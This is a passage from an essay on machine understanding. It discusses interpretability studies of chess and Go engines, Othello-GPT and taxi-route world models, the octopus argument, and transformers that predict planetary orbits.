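Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles in which only one move wins. They removed the puzzles that Leela's network got wrong and those that a much smaller network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve the latter. That left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. (Chess players name squares by column, a to h, and row, 1 to 8.) Black has to take the knight, and White then mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If the network looks ahead, then before the knight moves, something inside the network should already represent the rook's arrival on h4.

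To test this, they transplanted activations between positions. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered position, for example by adding a pawn, in which the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that the smaller network hardly reacted to, so that the difference was a subtle one. They then ran Leela's network on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the damage in log odds, which for a move with probability p are

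log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

The rook's move to h4 is the third move, counting Black's reply as the second. In layer 10, replacing the activations at the third move's square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The first move's square and the altered square matter for obvious reasons. Among the remaining squares, replacing the activations at the most important one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

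In later layers the first move's square mattered most, which suggests that information travels from the future move to the present one. Some of it travels through one attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares. The head has 4,096 weights for each position, one for every pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single weight that passes information from the third move's square to the first's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

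Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, so that the network could not use them to compute what a rook would do there. In puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the heads for the piece that makes the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

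This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in hard puzzles that the network solves, where one would most expect it. In 83% of these puzzles, Black's reply lands on the square White has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues do not describe the network's whole procedure. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares several lines, as a search would.

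Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer lines and to alternative lines. Probes could still find the square of the fifth move, but for the seventh they did only somewhat better than probes on a random network. In 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This result would be expected if the network compares the two lines.

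Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The important head seems to respond to the same pattern of captures whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five. But the distinction may matter less than it seems, because a network that represents a move nobody has played, works out its consequences and uses them to choose an earlier move is looking ahead, even if it does this by matching patterns.

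### Something like premises

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced a newer Leela network's computation in a position where White can checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. A person could defend the move with a short argument: White's bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's own knight blocks the rook on f7 from taking it, so it's checkmate.

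The researchers found internal features for the bishop's control of h7 and for the squares that Black's rook defends. When they strongly suppressed the bishop features, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 0.7%. When they made the network treat h7 as if the rook defended it, the probability fell to 9.3%. Both changes made the move less likely, just as denying the corresponding premise would weaken the argument for it.

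But 28.8% is very low for a mate in one, and the network gave a pawn capture a slightly higher probability. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. When they removed the pawn, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%, and erasing only the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. So the network had states that matched the premises of a good argument, but an irrelevant fact outweighed them.

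Whether these steps are inferences again depends on the account. They fit a broad definition of inference, and the look-ahead fits Huber's description of thinking as linking something perceived with something only imagined. They don't clearly meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions, because nobody has shown that the features combine as the parts of a sentence do. There is also no sign that the network takes the bishop's position to support the queen's move, as Boghossian requires. Lin and colleagues also found that the features most important to the network's top two moves overlap by only about 7%, so it seems to assess moves in parallel rather than one after another, as a person usually does.

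### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

The features in this example match ideas that chess players already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although AlphaZero trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not yet have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

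They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and assumed that each one corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for a vector v, with as few large entries as possible, such that at every step

v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on the rejected line).

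v stands for something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more of than the alternatives. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Most directions found in this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves from the final version in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and kept the concept if the early version could learn it. Of these concepts, they then kept the ones that fitted the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from grandmasters' games.

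Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without names or explanations for the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their individual scores rose from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12, from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they improved from 25% to 47% correct. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

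In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, so that Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The detour takes White an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leads to a better position for White if the pawn is on h6 but a lost one if it isn't.

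The experiment was small and had no control group. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move. The new puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may have learned only that the puzzles had surprising solutions. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, although they point out that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas routinely. A comparison group that studied equally surprising puzzles based on other concepts would help test this explanation.

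If the grandmasters learned the concepts, a player can pass on something general without stating it, much as a human master can teach by showing games. But this doesn't prove that AlphaZero understands the concepts, because people also learn from things that understand nothing, as astronomers learn from planets. Better evidence of understanding is that a single direction in AlphaZero's activations picked out a group of positions, and that training a weaker network on some of them helped it with the others. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search to find the concepts, though, so even this isn't evidence about the network alone.

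Professional Go players may have learned from programs in a similar way. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fate of one part of the board depends on others in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence peaked just after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a top professional. It has since stayed above its earlier level and closer to that of strong programs. However, the rise began around 2008, and a historical trend can't show its cause.

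### Dreyfus and McDowell on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early artificial intelligence, thought that human experts don't usually act on reasons either. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules, such as counting the value of the pieces, while experts see what to do without them. They asked the international master Julio Kaplan to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him about once a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Dreyfus called such activity skilled coping. Ryle had denied only that knowing how consists in knowing rules. Dreyfus went further and argued that concepts and reasons play no part in skilled action while it is going well.

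John McDowell replied in *What Myth?* (2007) that Dreyfus was wrong to assume that we use reason only when we step back from what we are doing. In McDowell's view, a skilled player's concepts already shape how she sees the board. She doesn't have to think "the rook will mate on h4" before she moves her knight, but she could identify that threat and give it as her reason. Dreyfus answered that being able to put a skill into concepts afterwards doesn't show that concepts guided the action.

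Leela's network weakens one argument for Dreyfus's view. It chooses a move in a single pass, without deliberating, yet in many puzzles its choice depends on a representation of a later move. So Kaplan could have been too busy to deliberate while some process in him still looked ahead. The network doesn't show that this happened, since a brain may work differently. Dreyfus could also reply that such a process isn't a player's reason for moving if she knows nothing about it.

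On McDowell's view, the network deserves less credit. Researchers can say that the network moved the knight because of the mate on h4, but the network itself can't give that reason or consider whether it is a good one. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves can do both. One explained that AlphaZero's queen move to d2 in a puzzle "stops Ne4 and protects f4" (Ne4 is a knight move to e4). Schut and colleagues use "concept" to mean a direction in a network's activations, whereas McDowell thinks that having a concept requires being able to reflect on it. AlphaZero could therefore have many concepts in Schut and colleagues' sense without having any in McDowell's.

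### The ring of stones

Dreyfus also argued, in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), that a neural network may generalise from its examples in ways that people find bizarre, because it doesn't share their bodies, needs and sense of what is relevant. Programs that play Go have since done this, although their lack of bodies and needs may have little to do with it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses rather than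 to play well in general.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that played without search and had been altered to block a simpler trick. Against ordinary KataGo, it won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Human amateurs, however, beat the adversary by defending the ring.

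People can also use the trick. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90% of games. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

KataGo's developers then began some of its practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program, still using a ring. In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo developer lightvector explained that one retrained network had improved mainly in positions close to the final capture. An opponent who made the capture inevitable much earlier could probably still win.

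*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses and defeated all of them with newly trained adversaries. The first was KataGo's own training on rings, which had continued for much longer by May 2024. An adversary still won 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

They also trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. The new adversary won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, so the training had helped somewhat. But the adversary from the last round won 42% even when KataGo examined 65,536.

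Finally, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that the older type learns a local way of checking whether a group is safe, which fails for larger groups. The transformer played at about the level of top professionals but still lost 78% of games to an adversary that also used rings. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may seldom face a ring.

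KataGo beats professionals in positions that nobody has seen before. To do that, it must judge correctly in most cases which groups are safe. But it also misjudged capture, the most basic rule of the game, with great confidence. On an ability-based account, KataGo understands Go within limits. Its understanding covers nearly all the positions that strong players reach but leaves out a class that they rarely produce.

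The case for understanding is weaker on a model-based account, which depends on what KataGo uses to judge a group. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was closed in one and open in the other. KataGo's activations were similar up to layer 25 but diverged sharply in a few places in layer 26. Training on rings changed the activations in the same places. These results suggest that KataGo judges closed rings differently, although the rule for capturing them is the same, but they don't reveal the whole procedure. KataGo probably has a very good approximation to the rule for familiar shapes, and so lacks what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding of this part of the game.

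Human experts have blind spots too. Grandmasters have overlooked mates in one, as Leela's network did when it ranked the pawn capture above one. But a beginner who has lost one ring of stones, or has been taught the trick, can defend rings of any size anywhere on the board, whereas KataGo trained on many examples and still lost when the ring had a slightly different shape.

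## Othello boards and taxi routes: inferring a world from records of moves

The chess and Go networks in the previous section receive the whole board as input, but a language model trained only on text has no direct access to what the text is about. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that such a model can't learn what the text means, however much text it is trained on.

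They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus fails, because a useful answer depends on knowing what sticks and bears are like. Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2,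 a language model of the time, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that text alone is only "form", so more text doesn't help a system learn meaning. They compare a language model to a system that has read every program on the website GitHub, but never seen their output, and is then asked to run one. They concede that real code often includes tests that pair inputs with outputs, and that a suitably equipped learner could get some of the meaning from those tests.

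Searle allowed that the man in his room could give perfect answers without understanding them. Bender and Koller make the riskier prediction that the answers will eventually go wrong. Current language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but they are not a clean counterexample, because many of them have also learned from photographs and from people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn meaning from such additional information. A cleaner test needs a network that learns from form alone, about a world small enough for researchers to check in detail.

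### A board the network never saw

The board game Othello provides such a world. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid. Each new disc must trap a straight line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, and the same disc may change colour many times in a game.

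In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or E6, without the colours of the discs or any record of which ones had changed. The network received the square names as arbitrary tokens, with no indication that C5 is next to C6 or that there is a board.

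In new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple probes, which only add up weighted activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with their own layer of neurons got only 1.7% wrong. Because a more powerful probe might work out the board by itself, they also trained probes of this kind on the untrained network, and these got about 26% wrong. Training the network must therefore have made the board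 much easier to recover.

Simple probes failed when they were trained to identify the colour of each disc. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained them to classify each square as "mine" (held by the player about to move), "yours" or "empty", and these probes were up to 99.6% accurate. This classification suits the task because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. But a simple probe can't recover the colours from it. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so the probe would have to reverse its answer depending on whose turn it is, which a single weighted sum can't do.

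To find out whether the network uses this board, Nanda and colleagues changed it. Suppose it is Black's turn, and an empty square, a white disc and a black disc lie side by side in a row. Black can play on the empty square because that would sandwich the white disc. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing to sandwich in that row. They made this kind of change inside the network by computing, at each layer,

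new activations = old activations + α × (the direction for "mine" at that square),

where α sets the strength of the change. The list of moves stayed the same.

They did this in 1,000 positions and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 2.7 errors per position without the intervention and 0.1 with it. Li and colleagues had got a similar result with a more complicated intervention, even for boards that can't arise in a legal game. No training game could have led to those boards, so the network can't have been relying on memories of similar games.

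The result holds across several network designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including the newer LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in very similar ways.

### Many small rules

A person with a list of moves could set up a board and play through the game. Othello-GPT can't do this in its activations. Nanda and colleagues found that it represents which discs the latest move turned over, but each move depends on the board left by the previous one, and the network's eight layers are too few to apply these changes one after another in a game that can last 60 moves.

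The network seems instead to combine many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, responds when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the next two squares in that line. It shifts the network's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", since the opponent has probably just captured some of them. The rule can be wrong because it doesn't check whose discs they were, and later layers have to correct it. It also doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. Millière and Buckner describe the collection as a "bag of heuristics", whose rules sometimes conflict but together give a reliable result.

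*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Perhaps the network has easier methods for these positions, since most of the remaining empty squares tend to be legal moves. But changing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it uses any such shortcuts alongside the board.

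Othello-GPT relies on its internal board to find legal moves, so the board counts as a world model, at least in a minimal sense. The patchwork of rules doesn't change this, since people also see how far away things are by combining many unreliable cues.

The patchwork does count against more ambitious claims. If the Othello network has learned the sandwiching rule separately for different parts of the board, it has less principled understanding, in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, than the network that learned to add. There is also no evidence that the Othello network uses its internal representation of the board to look ahead, as Leela's chess network does, although its training did not reward good moves over bad ones.

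### Directions through Manhattan

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a grid of seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. Players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

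Vafa and colleagues therefore designed stricter tests and applied them to networks that had learned to give directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example listed the origin, the destination and the turns, such as "north, north-east, east". Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

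One test compares two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. A taxi can continue in the same ways after either route, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues generated 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network also gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other. If any turn fell short, the pair failed.

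The other test uses routes that end in different places. Some series of turns will be possible from one place but not the other, and the network should identify them. A network that treated every turn as possible everywhere would pass the first test but fail this one.

They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, then checked whether it could still complete a legal route. The table shows their results for two taxi networks and two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and one on championship games. In Othello, "place" means a board position, and a detour is a legal move the network didn't choose.

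| | Same place: same continuations allowed | Different places: differences recognised | Legal to the end with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Taxi, random routes | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its routes legally without detours, but only 69% when 1% of turns were detours. The network trained on random routes was much less affected, though its rate fell to 74% when three quarters of its turns were detours.

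The most studied Othello network, trained on random games, passes almost perfectly, so a collection of local rules can produce coherent behaviour. The version trained on championship games did worse, probably because good play shows only part of what is possible. Similarly, shortest routes never include a wrong turn, so a network can learn to predict them without learning what to do after a wrong turn. But the championship version also had far fewer games to learn from, about 140,000, so the quality of play may not be the whole explanation.

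Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the networks' directions implied, starting from the real streets and adding new ones only when a route required them. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors didn't explain the network's map. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the network was in effect reconstructing the map at every turn and had no real conception of Manhattan.

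### A good map, badly used

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random routes and found that it has an accurate map. Its activations contain a direction for each intersection. When they changed the taxi's position inside the network to an intersection next to its destination, the network could predict the turn that would complete the ride. This worked in at least one ride for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

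The network also represents the streets. Beckmann and colleagues activated the direction for one intersection, entered a turn, and recorded which other intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. A separate part of the activations represents which way the destination lies. When they erased this part, the taxi kept to real streets but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

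The network sometimes misidentifies the taxi's current position. It represents each of more than 4,500 intersections as a direction in a small part of its activations, so many of these directions overlap. When a taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination, the signal for its current position gets weaker, and the signal for a different intersection can become stronger. The network may then predict a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so mixing them up often does no harm. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the interfering signals, the probability of illegal turns fell by between 63% and 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

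Vafa and colleagues' tests often create this situation. Training rides typically began nine turns from the destination, but the routes used to reconstruct the implied map connected places that were typically 32 turns apart. Forced detours also lengthen the ride by sending the taxi the wrong way. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined from the same-place test, the network's activations represented the correct intersection for both routes. Yet 94 pairs failed the test because the network got lost later, during the long continuations.

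This is a serious problem for the inference that a network whose implied map is incoherent must also have an incoherent internal map. However, the detailed account covers only the network trained on random routes, which had done best among the taxi networks. The network trained on shortest routes often failed to tell different places apart, and may really lack a good internal map.

Training networks differently may also help. An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier turn, so it doesn't have to keep a compact record of where the taxi is now. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to predict the next token and also to predict its own next internal state from only its current state and that token. This rewards it for keeping all the information it needs in the current state, and they report better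 results than ordinary training on tests of world models.

### Does understanding need one coherent map?

Vafa holds that a system understands a domain only if it has a stable world model that also works in unfamiliar conditions. This explains why the model trained on taxi routes, which fails after one detour, seems to understand so little of Manhattan. Someone who understands a city's layout can find another way when a street is closed, and her beliefs about which streets exist don't depend on how she arrived.

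Many people lack a fully coherent mental map of the city they live in. A resident may know the way from home to the station and from home to the market without realising that the station and the market are a street apart, and she may point in the wrong direction when asked where the river is. We would normally still say that she partly understands the city, and we could say the same of the taxi networks.

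The comparison is fair in that both maps have gaps, but the resident can also repair hers. If she comes out of a side street and finds herself at the station, she learns that two parts of her map connect, and she can use that connection from then on. The taxi network's weights don't change while it produces a route, and it can't detect an illegal turn because it receives only its own list of turns, with nothing to show that a street doesn't exist. This limitation comes partly from the test setup, and a fairer test would give the network some sign that it had made a mistake.

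The two taxi studies also show unusually clearly how the model-based and ability-based accounts of understanding differ. On a model-based account, the network trained on random routes understands the layout of Manhattan quite well, because it contains a map and uses it, whereas on an ability-based account it understands the layout only for fairly short rides. Beckmann and colleagues propose asking how well a network does several things, such as representing the streets, keeping track of its position and heading for its destination, rather than whether it has a world model. This is clearly a better way to explain the network's errors, though one still has to decide how badly a network can fail to keep track of its position and still count as understanding the layout.

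### What the octopus still lacks

Othello-GPT shows that training on form alone can produce more than a list of which tokens tend to follow which. Bender and Koller could accept this, since they allow that a system might learn hidden structure, such as grammar, from form, and they could count the board as the same kind of structure. A computer generated the games, so the moves didn't even involve real discs. Likewise, the taxi network represents how the streets connect, but nothing in its training indicates that people drive on them. The philosopher Cheryl Chen told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not.

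Millière and Buckner describe two main replies. According to theories of reference that go back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a person can refer to something she has never seen by using a word that others have passed down to her. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. But Kripke required a speaker to intend to use the word as others do, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Piantadosi and Hill give the other reply, that meaning comes from a concept's role among other concepts. For example, "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. Critics answer that the statistical patterns in a model may only imitate these roles.

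Whichever side is right about reference, the claim that the octopus's training would make it fail with the bear now looks doubtful. If A and B had often mentioned what breaks, what floats and what frightens animals, the octopus could have learned how these facts are connected, much as Othello-GPT did with the squares of the board. It might then have given A good advice without ever seeing a stick.

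Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, raise a different objection, that even a correct world model may fall short of human understanding. In one of their examples from the philosophy of science and mathematics, a person can check that every step of a proof is valid and still not understand why the theorem is true or what the idea behind the proof is. Similarly, a model that only tracks states and predicts what follows from them could get every state and prediction right and still miss the explanation.

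In Othello, a disc in a corner can never change colour, because an opponent can't place discs on opposite sides of it. A network with a perfect model of the board would predict this correctly in every game without needing to represent the general rule about corners or the reason for it. A beginner can grasp both in a minute and use them to plan a whole game.

An anonymous reviewer called Gupta and Pruthi's argument circular because it defined world models narrowly. The reviewer said that if a world model could also contain concepts such as "prime number", or the reason that corners are safe, it might capture what Gupta and Pruthi say is missing. They replied that if researchers may add any abstraction they like, the claim that understanding consists in having a world model can never be proved wrong. Both points seem right, and researchers can address both by naming the abstraction in advance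 and then looking for it, as Nanda and colleagues did for "mine" and "yours". For the safety of corners, researchers would have to find a state that responds to all four corners alike and show that changing it affects the network's predictions wherever a corner matters.

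## Planetary orbits and protein structures: right predictions without the physical law

A network could predict every game of Othello correctly without representing why a disc in a corner is safe. Astronomy has a famous example of the same gap between predicting and explaining. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but they didn't explain why orbits are ellipses, and they applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

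F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula implies Kepler's ellipses. It also answers questions that Kepler's rules can't, such as how the Earth would move if the Sun were twice as heavy.

A correct prediction can come from much less than Kepler had. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds* recounts how the eighteenth-century astronomer Johann Bode fitted a simple pattern to the planets' distances from the Sun. Measured in Earth's distance, the pattern from Venus outwards is 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, where n is 0 for Venus and rises by one at each step. For n = 6 this gives 19.6, and astronomers soon discovered Uranus at 19.2. The next value is 38.8, but Neptune is at 30.1. Nobody could have told from Uranus alone whether Bode had found a law or a coincidence.

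### Ten million simulated solar systems

Keyon Vafa, who led the taxi-route tests, also studied whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, would learn the law of gravity that Newton used to explain them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network learned to predict the next positions of the star and planets from their earlier positions, given at regular intervals. In solar systems it had not seen before, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

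The researchers looked for something like Newton's law in the network by examining how it extrapolates from a little new data. Countless rules fit any small set of examples, so what a learner concludes depends on its prior assumptions. A physicist who knows the force on Mars at a few points of its orbit can work out the force at the other points, because she assumes that it depends on the masses and the distance. A learner without that assumption could fill the gaps in many other ways.

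Vafa and colleagues made 100 small sets of examples, each of which assigned numbers to points on orbits using a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities in Newton's theory. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each set and compared the copies' predictions for other orbits. If the network relied on Newton's quantities, it should make similar predictions for situations in which those quantities are nearly the same. It often didn't, and it also often made similar predictions for very different situations.

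They also tested the network on force directly. They fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. A simple method that was given the masses, positions and velocities did well with the same number of examples. They then fine-tuned the network on thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including

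F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1 ÷ m₁),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Three of the five leave out distance altogether. The simple method led to Newton's law in every sample.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are better evidence that the network learned no general law than that it learned five bad ones, because a program that searches for formulas will return one even when the predictions are mostly error.

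### Did the test erase the law?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it can destroy what it is supposed to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and used a simple probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's values had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, where 1 is perfect. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force much easier to read.

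Internò and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, the activations carried less information about the planet's speed and distance from the star, but still carried information about mass. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, which has only one Sun. It doesn't explain the failure in the larger test, where Vafa and colleagues used stars of many different masses.

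Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. When Internò and colleagues probed a network that was bad at predicting simulated explosions of stars, they found almost no trace of the gas's total internal energy. After fine-tuning, the network predicted that energy fairly well, presumably because the fine-tuning had taught it to.

The objection shows that failure to transfer does not prove the law is absent, and Othello provides further evidence. In Vafa and colleagues' extrapolation test, a transformer trained on Othello games did no better than one that started from random weights. Yet causal interventions had shown that a similar network uses an internal representation of the board to find legal moves. A network can therefore use a representation for its original task without using it to learn a new one.

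However, Internò and colleagues haven't shown that the orbit network contains Newton's law. They report no experiment in which changing the force inside the network changes the planet's path, so the network could contain information about the force without ever using it. The formula they fitted to the probe's values contains 1/r², but adds it to a leftover expression instead of multiplying it by the two masses. Vafa and colleagues' result still matters for adapting such a network to new problems, since fine-tuning is a standard way to do that, and a physicist who studied a few examples with the same Sun would still take distance into account.

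### Kepler's network and Newton's network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. To an untrained network, neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as two random words. Even after training, the tokens' positions could be read from the network only roughly, and without accurate positions a network can't calculate the distance between objects.

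Liu and colleagues therefore gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added random errors during training so that the transformers learned to cope with their own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions the transformers could use. In Newton's theory two are enough, because over a short time step t,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t².

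The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star.

When a transformer could use 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less precisely. When it could use only two, the reverse was true. So the first network resembled Kepler and the second Newton, although both had learned the same task from the same kind of data. The Keplerian network predicted better, since fitting a curve through many points reduces the effect of errors in any one of them. Training a network to predict well may therefore make it less likely to learn the physical law.

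Liu and colleagues suggest that only the Newtonian network would work in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. One test would be a collision that knocks a planet off course halfway through its orbit. The Newtonian network should recover within two steps, whereas the Keplerian one would still be fitting an ellipse to positions from before the collision. But even the Newtonian network has learned only part of Newton's law. The star had the same mass in all their simulations, so the network couldn't learn how the force depends on mass.

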